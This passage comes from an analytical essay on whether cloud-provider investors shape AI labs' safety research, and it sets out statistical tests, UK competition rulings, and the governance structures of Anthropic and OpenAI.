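Anthropic held its position. By September, 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from it, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation a month later, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing.

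This is good evidence that a lab with powerful investors can refuse a demand at great expense, but weaker evidence that Anthropic would defy its cloud providers, because none of them is known to have asked it to give in. Anthropic also had reasons to refuse. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and some investors told Reuters that Amodei could not back down without alienating employees and customers.

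The dispute also differed from the situations in which influence by omission is most likely. The Pentagon made an explicit demand and set a deadline, so Anthropic had to make a choice that the public could see. A researcher who quietly drops an idea about a provider's data centre faces no deadline, and customers would not publicly applaud the researcher for keeping it.

### When Amazon reported a flaw in Claude

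Investors do not always want safety problems kept private. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The Commerce Department soon ordered Anthropic to suspend the model on national security grounds.

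Amazon told the government about the flaw despite having good financial reasons to keep quiet. This is evidence that cloud investors don't always want to hide bad news about a lab.

Amazon also sells competing models, though these reports don't show that it acted for that reason. The episode could still have made Anthropic's staff more cautious about Amazon, because they had seen its chief executive contact the government shortly before Anthropic lost a major product. It is unknown whether the episode changed what they studied.

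### What the record can attribute to investors

Documents and witnesses confirm that investors have tied labs' funding to revenue, influenced the choice of directors and, in Amazon's case, alerted the government to a flaw. No case so far shows that a lab dropped a safety study or withheld a result, or that its staff kept a criticism to themselves, because of a cloud investor. In the cases with good evidence that a lab restricted its researchers, the pressure came from the lab's own managers or owner.

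That makes a large and general effect on safety research unlikely, but a small effect on a few subjects could easily go unnoticed. If a lab would otherwise publish two papers a year on the security of its provider's data centres, and fear of the provider stopped one in ten, the lab would lose one paper every five years. That loss would be too small to detect in any of these counts.

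## What evidence would show that an investor had this effect?

A study that nobody proposes leaves no record, so investigators have to infer what is missing from evidence such as a lab's papers, its rejected proposals or its researchers' accounts. They also have to rule out other causes, because a large investment usually comes with new staff and new products, and either can change a lab's research.

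Suppose a lab publishes 40 papers in the year before a cloud provider invests, five of them on topics sensitive for that provider. In the year after, it publishes 80, with six on those topics, so their share falls from 12.5% to 7.5%. Perhaps its researchers avoided the topics, or perhaps the lab spent the money on people who work on other things. The same amount from a funder with no cloud business might have led to the same figures.

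Researchers could look for an investor's influence in five ways.

| Test | Data needed | Comparison | Expected result if the investor has an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after a deal | Papers by topic and date | Labs that made no such deal | Sensitive topics lose more ground at the funded lab |
| Crossed comparison | Papers or proposals from labs with different investors | Topics sensitive for the other lab's investor | Each lab neglects its own investor's topics |
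| Project log | Every proposal, decision and result | Other projects of similar cost and promise | The lab refuses, drops or withholds more of the sensitive ones |
| Anonymous survey | Answers from researchers at several labs | The same questions about other companies | Staff hold back most about their own investor |
| Internal documents | Emails, minutes and drafts | Documents about similar projects that are not sensitive | People mention the investor's reaction as a reason |

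Whoever runs these tests should decide which topics are sensitive for each investor before seeing any results. Otherwise they could pick whatever topics the lab happened to neglect, a problem Polsby raised about the study of non-events.

### Before and after a funding deal

Economists often estimate the effect of a policy by comparing changes among those it affected with changes among those it did not. They call this difference-in-differences. For a lab, the formula would be

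*Effect* = (*F*_after − *F*_before) − (*C*_after − *C*_before)

Here *F* is the share of the funded lab's papers on sensitive topics, and *C* is the average share at labs that made no such deal. Suppose the share falls from 12% to 8% at the funded lab and from 10% to 9% at the others. The effect is −4 − (−1) = −3, which means the share fell three percentage points more at the funded lab than at the others.

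This estimate is right only if the gap between the funded lab and the others would have stayed the same without the deal, an assumption that economists call parallel trends. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but earlier years provide some evidence. In the example, the funded lab was two points ahead before the deal and one point behind a year later. If it had been three points ahead the year before that, its lead was already shrinking by a point a year. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) develops a version of the method that assumes such a trend would have continued. Under that assumption, the lab would have been one point ahead without the deal, so the estimated effect shrinks from three points to two.

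Investors also choose when to give money. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) examines comments that US companies and nonprofits sent to federal agencies about proposed rules between 2003 and 2016. In the year after a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the two were 76% more likely to comment on the same rule. Their comments were also most similar in wording that year. The study compared each pair with itself in other years, so a long-standing relationship could not explain the increase.

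The gifts may have changed the nonprofits' positions, or companies may have given money to nonprofits that already agreed with them on an upcoming issue, although Bertrand and colleagues point out that the second would take very precise targeting. With an AI lab, only the first kind of effect would count as the investor's influence, because a lab whose plans already suited the investor would have done the same research anyway.

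A sudden event that reveals what a funder dislikes can be a better test than a new investment, because it doesn't necessarily bring money and staff too. In early 2025, a list of words that the US government considered undesirable became public. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat*, found that economists at universities that relied heavily on the National Science Foundation, a government funder, then sharply reduced their use of these words in sensitive contexts. The drop was largest for content about gender, race and the environment. This is good evidence that researchers respond to a funder's dislikes, but these researchers had a list of what to avoid, whereas a lab's staff would have to guess. Some economists may also have changed only their wording and kept their topics.

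Amazon's June 2026 report to the government about a flaw in Claude may be the closest comparable event at an AI lab. Investigators could check whether Anthropic's researchers have since written less about Amazon's products but as much as before about other companies' products.

Rohner and colleagues could study many economists, but only a handful of labs have made large deals with cloud providers. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated a comparison between one treated unit and 100 untreated ones when the treatment had no effect. A standard test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time did so 84% of the time. With five treated units, the rate was still 15%. Collecting more papers from the same lab does not solve this problem, because all of them reflect whatever else happened at that lab.

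Better statistical tests need either many unaffected labs or a long, stable period before the investment to estimate normal variation. There are few leading AI labs, and their research has not been stable. Even if six labs are otherwise alike, the only one with a new investor will show the largest fall one time in six by chance alone.

The comparison labs may be affected too. A lab that hopes to get funding from the same cloud provider next year has a reason now to avoid topics that are sensitive for the provider. Both groups would then avoid those topics, and the formula would understate the effect.

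Investigators can also check whether a lab's research changes when it becomes less dependent on an investor. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 reduced its need for any one investor's capital. If fear of losing that capital had kept some topics off its research agenda, those topics should begin to appear over the next few years. If they don't, either that fear was not the cause or Anthropic's dependence on the same companies for compute was enough to keep the topics off the agenda.

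### How many papers would the test need?

Suppose 12% of a lab's papers dealt with a sensitive topic before a deal, and investigators want to be able to detect a fall to 8%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing the fall if it is real. In each period they need

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.12 − 0.08)² ≈ 880 papers

In the normal distribution, 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The middle bracket reflects how much the two shares vary by chance, and the last bracket is the square of the fall.

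No lab with an outside cloud investor publishes close to that many papers in a year. The table uses totals from Strauss and colleagues, who covered 63 months, and Delaney and colleagues, who covered 31.

| Papers counted | Total | Average per year | Years to reach 880 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all generative AI | 62 | 12 | 75 |
| OpenAI, all generative AI | 64 | 12 | 72 |
| Google DeepMind, all generative AI | 969 | 185 | 5 |
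| Five companies, safety and reliability | 383 | 73 | 12 |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, technical safety | 80 | 31 | 28 |

The first three rows count only each lab's share of joint papers, so they understate how many papers it contributed to. Anthropic has also published more in recent years. But even at 20 papers on extreme risks a year, the number the Future of Life Institute counted for 2025, Anthropic would need 44 years to publish 880 papers before a deal and another 44 to publish 880 after it. Google DeepMind could reach 880 in about five years, but it belongs to a cloud provider and has no outside provider to fear.

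Investigators would need fewer papers to detect a larger effect. To detect a fall from 12% to 4%, they would need about 180 papers in each period. If the topic disappeared altogether, they would need about 60, though the formula slightly underestimates the number required when numbers are this small. A lab that publishes 20 papers a year would take three years to produce 60.

These figures are for a simple comparison of one lab before and after a deal. Difference-in-differences needs more papers, because the comparison labs' shares also vary by chance. If those labs stayed at 12%, the investigators would need about 1,900 papers in each of the four groups.

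Counting published papers can reveal only very large effects at a single lab. To find smaller ones, investigators need to count something more numerous, such as proposals.

### The crossed comparison

Suppose one lab depends on company A and another on company B. Investigators could list the topics sensitive for A but not B, and those sensitive for B but not A, then measure what share of each lab's research covers the topics on each list.

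| | Topics sensitive for A | Topics sensitive for B |
|---|---|---|
| Lab funded by A | 6% | 10% |
| Lab funded by B | 9% | 7% |

The first lab does four points less work on A's topics than on B's, while the second does two points more. The difference between these gaps, (6 − 10) − (9 − 7), is −6 points. This is the two investors' combined effect, or −3 points each if they are equally influential.

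This comparison separates an investor's effect from the lab's own interest better than the other tests do. A lab that dislikes all embarrassing findings about AI products would have low figures in both columns, and a dull or expensive topic would have low figures in both rows. Subtraction removes both differences, leaving only what is specific to each lab's relationship with its own investor. Beattie and colleagues' study of car recalls and newspaper advertising was convincing because it used a similar comparison.

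The first lab may have ties to A beyond the investment. If it also sells its model through A's cloud, it might avoid A's topics to protect its own sales. Its contract might also forbid it to discuss A's systems. But it knows more about A's platform than the second lab does, which should make research on that platform easier. A third lab that sells through A but has no investment from A would help investigators separate the effects of the sales relationship from those of the investment.

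Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, used a comparison of this kind on a large scale. They wanted to know whether drug companies buy smaller firms in order to stop competing products, and they followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. A project "overlapped" with its buyer if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same disease in the same way. In simplified form, their equation is

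*Development* = β × (*Acquired* × *After* × *Overlap*) + γ × (*Acquired* × *After*) + other terms

*Development* records whether a project made visible progress in a given year. The second term accounts for how any project changes after it is acquired, so β measures the additional change when the project threatens the buyer's own products. Cunningham and colleagues found that overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to continue than other acquired projects. Before the acquisitions, the two groups had progressed at similar rates.

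They then checked other explanations. The result also held for firms that had only one drug, which suggests that buyers weren't just keeping the best of several projects and dropping the rest. Only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyers, so hiring the scientists was probably not the main motive. The effect was concentrated where the buyer faced little competition and had many years left on its patent, and so had the most to lose. If investors affect labs in a similar way, the effect should be largest where the lab is most dependent on the investor and the finding would cost the investor the most.

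A company that buys a drug project can order its new employees to stop work, so the 23.4% may be largely due to such orders. Similarly, a crossed comparison of AI labs could show that an investor affected a lab's research, but not whether the investor had asked for the change.

OpenAI and Anthropic suited this test well while they had different cloud investors, but since November 2025 they have come to share Microsoft and Amazon, and Google is now the only one they don't share. However, investigators could check whether Anthropic has become gentler towards Microsoft's products since Microsoft invested in it, while treating the products of companies that did not invest as before.

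The closest recent work on technology funding concerns social media. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, collected 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They sorted the articles into five topics by the earlier work they cited.

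If these ties were unrelated to topic, they should be about equally common in all five. That was roughly true of mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis. But ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, and sparse in research on how platforms work. This fits the worry that companies would rather have scientists study users' choices than product design. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot definitively show that industry money redirected anyone's attention. Scientists who build theories of networks may have less use for a company's help.

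Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted a tie to any of the four companies, whichever platform the article was about. A study that matched each tie to the company's own platform could test whether researchers with ties to Meta avoid studying Facebook's design but still examine YouTube's, and whether researchers with ties to Google, which owns YouTube, do the opposite. It would have to rely on relatively few people, because a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support.

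Hidden funding is another difficulty. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked the CVs of the journals' academic editors and found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which companies had funded those editors. Some apparently independent authors may also have had industry money, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. Investments in AI labs are much easier to trace.

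*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that industry-funded AI papers increasingly cite one another. Gnewuch thinks this raises questions about large companies' control over research topics. But researchers who work on similar problems naturally cite each other, and citations do not show which topics researchers left out.

### A log of projects

A lab could keep a log of every project its researchers propose, with the expected cost, the decision, the reason and the outcome. An outside auditor could then compare the finished projects with the lab's publications and ask about any that were never published.

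To compare equally promising proposals, the auditor could ask several experts to rate how promising each one was and how sensitive it was for the investor, without telling them which ones the lab had approved. Suppose a year's log contains 200 proposals, 40 of them sensitive. The lab approves 24 of the other 160, or 15%. At that rate it would approve six of the sensitive ones, but it approves only two. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size roughly one time in ten. If the next year's figures were the same, the probability of the combined gap arising by chance would be about one in fifty. An auditor can therefore get a useful answer from a log within a few years, while counting papers might take decades.

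Announcements don't reliably show which projects a company has ended. In Cunningham and colleagues' data, companies had reported only 14% of drug projects as terminated, although earlier research implied that more than 80% of such projects end without success. The researchers therefore had to treat a lack of visible progress as a sign that a company had given up. Outsiders can't do the same for an AI lab, because its experiments don't appear in commercial databases from an early stage, as drug projects do. A reader of *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* objected to counting publications for a similar reason, arguing that public data can't show what share of work on advanced language models concerns safety, because labs publish little of their work on those models.

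A missing publication can also have an innocent explanation. Delaney and colleagues mention researchers who don't want to write a paper. The auditor would have to check whether this happens more often with sensitive results than with others.

The log's main flaw is that it misses ideas researchers have already learned not to propose. The approval rate may still look normal because the remaining proposals are milder. Managers who know an auditor will read their reasons may also write "low priority" instead of mentioning the investor. A log that starts before a deal is much more useful, because it can show whether certain kinds of proposal stopped coming in afterwards.

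### Asking the researchers

An anonymous survey could ask researchers how often they had dropped or softened an idea, including ideas they never wrote down, because of an investor, because of their own managers, and because of a company with no stake in the lab. If they did so about equally often in all three cases, their caution would have little to do with the investor.

Some people will not admit to holding back even in an anonymous survey. A list experiment gives them more protection. The researcher randomly splits respondents into two groups and asks everyone how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. One group's list has an extra, sensitive statement. *The association between Marital Locus of Control and break-up intentions* (2023), which used a list experiment to ask about people's thoughts of leaving their partner, traces the method to Miller's 1984 work.

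Suppose 400 lab researchers take part. Half of them see these four statements about the past year:

- I reviewed a colleague's paper.
- I changed teams.
- I spoke at a conference.
- I trained a model from scratch.

Half the researchers see four statements and report only how many are true of them. The other half do the same with those four and a fifth: "I dropped or softened an idea because an investor might object." If the first group's average is 1.90 and the second group's is 2.05, the difference is 0.15, so an estimated 15% of the researchers dropped or softened an idea for this reason. The method gives this estimate without anyone having to admit it individually. The estimate is right only if people count honestly and the fifth statement doesn't change how they answer the other four.

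A list experiment is also very imprecise. If individual counts typically differ from the average by about one, the 95% confidence interval runs from −5% to 35%, which includes zero. Narrowing the margin to five points either way would take about 6,500 safety researchers, almost certainly more than any lab employs. A direct question to the same 400 people would have a margin of only about 3.5 points, although it would miss those who lied. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, reviewed thirty years of list experiments and found that in common applications they were too small to detect the dishonesty they were supposed to correct. At a single lab, a well-protected direct question would probably work better.

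The protection is also incomplete, because a researcher for whom all five statements are true has to answer "five", which reveals the secret. As *Confidence interval for the sensitive fraction in Item Count Technique model* (2024) notes, the sensitive group can avoid suspicion altogether only by answering zero, so a nervous person has a reason to underreport. Choosing ordinary statements that are rarely all true of the same person reduces the danger.

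In a survey about self-censorship, people who don't answer may be a bigger problem than people who lie. PsyPost's *Psychology professors often self-censor on controversial topics, study finds* describes a survey sent to 4,603 psychology professors, of whom 470 replied. Suppose a survey had the same response rate, and a fifth of those who replied said they had avoided a topic. The true figure could be anywhere from 2%, if none of the others had avoided one, to 92%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but frightened and contented researchers both have reasons not to reply.

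A survey also needs a comparison group. AcademicJobs' *Recent Survey Uncovers Widespread Self-Censorship Among Faculty* reports that the nonprofit Ithaka S+R polled 4,003 US researchers. In the 21 states with laws against teaching "divisive concepts", 29% said they had deliberately limited their topics because of these restrictions. To estimate the laws' effect, one would also need to know how many researchers in other states limit their topics for political reasons. Likewise, the share of Anthropic researchers who say they limit their topics would reveal little about an investor's effect without the same figure from a lab with no cloud investor.

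Even if all staff answered a survey honestly, it would miss people who no longer notice that they avoid a topic, and people the lab never hired.

### Internal documents

Emails, minutes and drafts can show why someone made a decision, which the statistical tests cannot. The most useful documents date from before the decision, when nobody yet had a reason to justify it. Investigators should compare them with documents about similar projects that did not affect the investor. If managers asked "how will they take this?" only about projects that affected the investor, the lab's dependence on that investor probably mattered to them.

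Bertrand and colleagues quote a leaked email about people whom the chemical company Monsanto was funding to defend its weedkiller Roundup. An executive wrote that "the key will be keeping Monsanto in the background". Counting comments or papers could not have established that motive. Regulators and litigants can obtain such records without a leak. In the AI industry, the FTC's 2025 report drew on companies' internal documents, and the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* revealed Microsoft's messages about OpenAI's board.

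Finding no written evidence of an investor's influence shifts the probability much less than finding some. Suppose investigators think there is a 20% chance that a lab dropped a project because of its investor. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance somebody wrote this down if it happened, and a 1% chance of finding a message that looks like such evidence if it didn't. Finding a message would raise the probability to 83%, but finding none would lower it only to 17%. Anticipatory restraint is especially hard to find in documents because the person holding back may never tell anyone.

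Documents from a lawsuit are also selective, and few lawsuits have been about research agendas. A set of emails may prove that a lab gave in to an investor once without showing how often it did so.

### What would count against the hypothesis?

People who suspect an investor of influencing a lab's safety research should say in advance what evidence would change their minds, because afterwards they could explain away almost anything. If the lab publishes nothing about its investor, they can attribute that to fear, and if it publishes a criticism, they can dismiss it as a token gesture.

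A crossed comparison that found no difference would be the strongest evidence against the hypothesis, as long as it was precise enough. An estimate of zero with a margin of error of one percentage point would rule out a fall of four points, but with a margin of ten points it would rule out very little. Most tests of a single lab would have a wide margin because there are so few papers.

The deal is an unlikely cause if research on a topic was already declining before the lab and the investor began to talk, or if it declined just as fast at labs with no cloud investor. It would also count against the hypothesis if labs that could easily replace an investor neglected topics related to it at least as much as labs that depended on it heavily.

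A log of research proposals would be evidence against investor influence if staff kept submitting sensitive proposals after the deal, and the lab approved them and published the resulting work as often as it did for other proposals of equal promise. Interviews would also be evidence against it if former staff with no shares to lose described plenty of pressure from managers but recalled no concern about an investor. Neither result would rule out an occasional study being dropped because of the investor, but together they would make it unreasonable to keep treating investor influence as an important cause of gaps in the lab's research.

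### Which tests are strongest, and who could run them?

The crossed comparison is the strongest test if investigators can apply it to proposals from several labs, because it best accounts for the lab's own interests and there are more proposals than papers. A single lab's project log ranks second, and internal documents rank third. One clear message can settle a particular case, but documents seldom show how common such cases are. The before-and-after comparison ranks fourth because few labs have made large deals and much else changed at the same time. Surveys are the weakest evidence, though they may be the best way to find topics for the other tests to examine.

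Today, outsiders can mostly run only weaker tests of this effect. A university team could compare papers published before November 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic still had different cloud investors, and could interview former staff. This would probably detect only a large effect. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies control the data scientists need to study their products and provide much of the funding for that research. A team that took a cloud provider's money to study cloud providers' influence would be open to the same influence as the labs.

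Regulators and courts can demand documents, and an order like the FTC's in 2024 could cover rejected research proposals. Only the labs can create a full project log. They could start now, and the sooner they do the better, because nobody can reliably reconstruct a list of abandoned ideas years later. If several labs used the same format and gave an independent auditor access, the auditor could run the crossed comparison without publishing anyone's unfinished ideas. Anthropic already plans to let outside evaluators monitor how it divides its compute, and it could also give them its proposals.

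## How do outsiders judge whether a lab's independence is real?

Most tests that could detect an investor's influence need records that labs keep private, so for now regulators, shareholders and journalists judge a lab's independence by standards that other professions developed for other purposes. Competition regulators ask whether an investor can control a company. Accountants and stock exchanges ask whether someone's financial ties are too large for others to trust their judgement. Academics ask who decides what a researcher may study and publish.

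| Standard | What it examines | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Whether an investor can affect a company's policy | UK merger law presumes material influence above 25% of votes, but an investor can have it with fewer or none |
| Financial ties | How much money passes between two parties | For auditors, 15% of fees from one client two years running. For Nasdaq directors, payments above 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more |
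| Freedom to inquire and publish | Who grants access, who pays and who can stop publication | None agreed |

### Material influence

UK merger law recognises three levels of control. An investor with a controlling interest usually has most of the votes. One with de facto control can determine the company's policy without a majority. Material influence, the lowest level, lets an investor affect the policy but not determine it. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the law, presumes material influence above 25% of the votes because that is enough to block some important shareholder resolutions. It may also investigate smaller stakes, or an investor with no votes if the company depends on it for supplies or money.

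Article 19 (2024), a free-expression campaign group, urged the CMA to investigate AI partnerships fully, arguing that big technology companies had "carefully structured deals to avoid scrutiny". The CMA closed all three of its cases involving the leading labs without a full merger investigation.

| Partnership | Date of decision | What the CMA concluded about influence |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Nothing, because Anthropic's UK business was too small for the CMA to have jurisdiction |
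| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google did not have material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had a high degree of material influence, but not de facto control |

The fullest evidence is in the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. OpenAI at first denied this, and told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial products. In a later submission, OpenAI named five critical inputs through which Microsoft could influence it, and gave examples of Microsoft doing so. The CMA removed the names of the inputs from the published decision.

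The CMA concluded that Microsoft could use its control of compute to put significant pressure on OpenAI, and that this might affect OpenAI's "incentives to act independently". In early 2023, OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with another company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, though the published text does not explain why. But Microsoft seems to have been content for OpenAI to make a deal with Apple, and OpenAI found new investors and new sources of compute. The CMA saw these as signs that Microsoft could not determine OpenAI's policy.

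The CMA judged Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's executives and staff also put pressure on the board. The CMA did not think Microsoft's role in choosing the new directors was decisive.

Google's position at Anthropic looked much weaker in the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Google had no votes and no board seat. It could consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but other investors had similar rights and might want different things. Anthropic also bought compute from Amazon and sold its models through several channels. The CMA read many of the companies' internal documents and found that most of their contact was about technical matters. It found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests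 in setting its commercial policy.

According to a footnote to that decision, when the CMA assesses material influence, it may consider whether a company would be less willing to pursue some strategies because it expected them to cause conflict with the investor. Such anticipatory restraint is close to influence by omission, and the CMA can treat it as a sign of influence even if the investor has done nothing. The CMA did not find any at Anthropic, which is therefore evidence of independence, at least in commercial matters in 2024.

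### Why "no merger" does not mean independent research

In these cases, "policy" means how a company behaves in the market, including its strategy and commercial objectives. A lab could set its own prices, choose its own customers and still avoid studying its provider's data centres. The CMA was checking for signs of lost competition, so it had no reason to look for safety studies that nobody had proposed.

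The CMA can also close a case without deciding whether an investor has influence. *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) lists compute contracts, distribution agreements and consultation rights as factors that could contribute to material influence. The CMA did not decide whether Amazon had such influence, because Anthropic's UK turnover was not above £70 million and the two companies together did not supply 25% of any relevant UK market. The decision therefore does not show that Amazon had no influence.

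The turnover threshold has since risen to £100 million. Anthropic's revenue has grown so much that it would pass this with only about 0.2% of its sales in the UK. The CMA would still need a new reason to act, such as an increase in Amazon's control, because it normally has only four months to intervene after a deal is completed or becomes public.

Time limits also explain the outcome for Microsoft. The CMA could no longer act on the material influence that Microsoft had acquired in 2019, so it could intervene only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control. It closed the case after finding that Microsoft had a lot of influence but that the influence had not increased to that level.

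A finding that an investor influences a lab does not show that the lab's research changed. According to the CMA's account of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue. This is some evidence that Microsoft's influence over OpenAI's business did not extend to its research agenda. However, the account covers how the two companies divided responsibilities, not whether anyone at OpenAI avoided research that Microsoft might dislike.

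### Who has the votes at Anthropic

Since its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic has had five classes of shares, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and Anthropic's founders | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | No |
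| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose those directors as long as they agree. If most of the founders cannot agree, the votes from their special share split the same way as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders lose the special share once fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days.

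Suppliers that bought shares in the private sale held alongside Anthropic's public offering received Class N shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) lists the buyers as Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. A supplier cannot vote these shares, but they gain votes if it sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Suppliers also have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw some of its financing and what happens if it misses a payment, though Zinner notes that these contracts do not show that anyone has pressured Anthropic.

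The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to counterbalance the pursuit of profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees themselves. In 2024, Anthropic told the CMA that, to its knowledge, no trustee worked or had ever worked at Google. But two of the four current trustees, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, joined in 2026, so that answer doesn't cover them.

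The trust's right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board is useful only if it fills its seats. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, noted in early October that one of the trust's four seats was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Anthropic's chief executive could break a tie.

The trust also has little direct power over research. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) says they can stop company decisions, but they would apparently have to do this mainly through the directors they choose. If a manager rejected a study of Amazon's security, the trustees would probably hear about it only if an employee or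 director told them. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The other two trustees run a health charity and a national security think tank.

### Who can overrule the trust?

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by lawyers who worked on the trust, explains that a sufficiently large majority of stockholders could act as a check on the trustees. The required majority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. The lawyers wrote that Anthropic saw the trust as "a kind of modest experiment".

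*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026) calls this check a "kill switch" because it would let investors fire the trustees. The paper argues that Anthropic had good reason to include one. When Unilever bought the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, it agreed to an independent board to protect the company's social mission. In the paper's view, the board harmed investors and achieved the opposite of its mission. If an independent body has bad judgement, outsiders can't correct it without the power to remove it. But trustees whom investors can fire may avoid decisions those investors would strongly dislike, for the same reason that a lab might avoid certain studies.

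Outsiders could not see how shareholders could override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The charter in force shortly before the listing contained no way for shareholders to override the trust without its consent. After reading the charter, loops concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

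The listing changed which shareholders matter most. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If so, Amazon and Google cannot remove the trust by themselves, which protects it from them. But the founders and employees would lose money if a research finding reduced Anthropic's value. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the listing price, although the founders have pledged to give most of their equity away.

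### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI's structure gives a nonprofit more direct power over safety. After the reorganisation of October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the company and could appoint and remove all its directors. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to take safety measures, including halting the release of a model. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that, on safety and security questions, the company's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

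Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power to halt a release themselves. But they are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, whereas most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. At the time of the reorganisation, every member of the foundation's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. Directors who had approved a product launch on one board would therefore have to judge it again on the other.

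OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general gives them a legal way to hold the company to its promises, but it may not be permanent. Fortune (2026) quotes a prediction that OpenAI could ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the company's structure made a stock market listing difficult.

Neither structure protects the research agenda. A committee that can stop a dangerous model needs evidence that the model is dangerous, and the lab's managers decide which studies to run. They could skip a study that might upset an investor without giving the committee anything to vote on.

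### What if labs had to follow auditors' rules?

A company pays the auditor who checks its accounts, so auditors have had to work out how much dependence on a client is too much. The International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants distinguishes independence of mind, which US rules call independence "in fact", from independence in appearance. Auditors have independence of mind if outside pressure does not affect their judgement. They lack independence in appearance if a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that such pressure does affect their judgement.

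A lab could be independent in fact but not in appearance, or the reverse. One that rents all its compute from a single company might still publish every finding about that company. Another might have five suppliers and an independent board, while its managers quietly reject every project that could annoy one of the suppliers. This influence by omission is a failure of independence in fact, but outsiders can usually see only the appearance.

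For audits of listed companies, banks and other organisations of public interest, the code sets a fee threshold. If one client provides more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees two years in a row, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review its work before it issues the second year's opinion. If the dependence continues for five years, the firm must normally give up the client. The code also forbids audit firms from owning shares in companies they audit.

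One could apply the rule to AI labs by treating the lab as the auditor and its largest cloud provider as the client, since the lab's safety researchers may have to evaluate the provider's products. The result for Anthropic depends on which money one counts.

| What one counts | Largest provider's share | Above 15%? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue through cloud marketplaces, 2025 | More than 20% | Yes |
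| Revenue through cloud marketplaces, January to September 2026 | At least 14.7% | Almost certainly |
| Capital raised before the listing | About 16% (Google) | Just |
| Capital raised, including the listing | About 13% (Google) | No |
| Compute and infrastructure commitments | About 14% (Google), or roughly a quarter with its planned chip purchases | Only with the chips |

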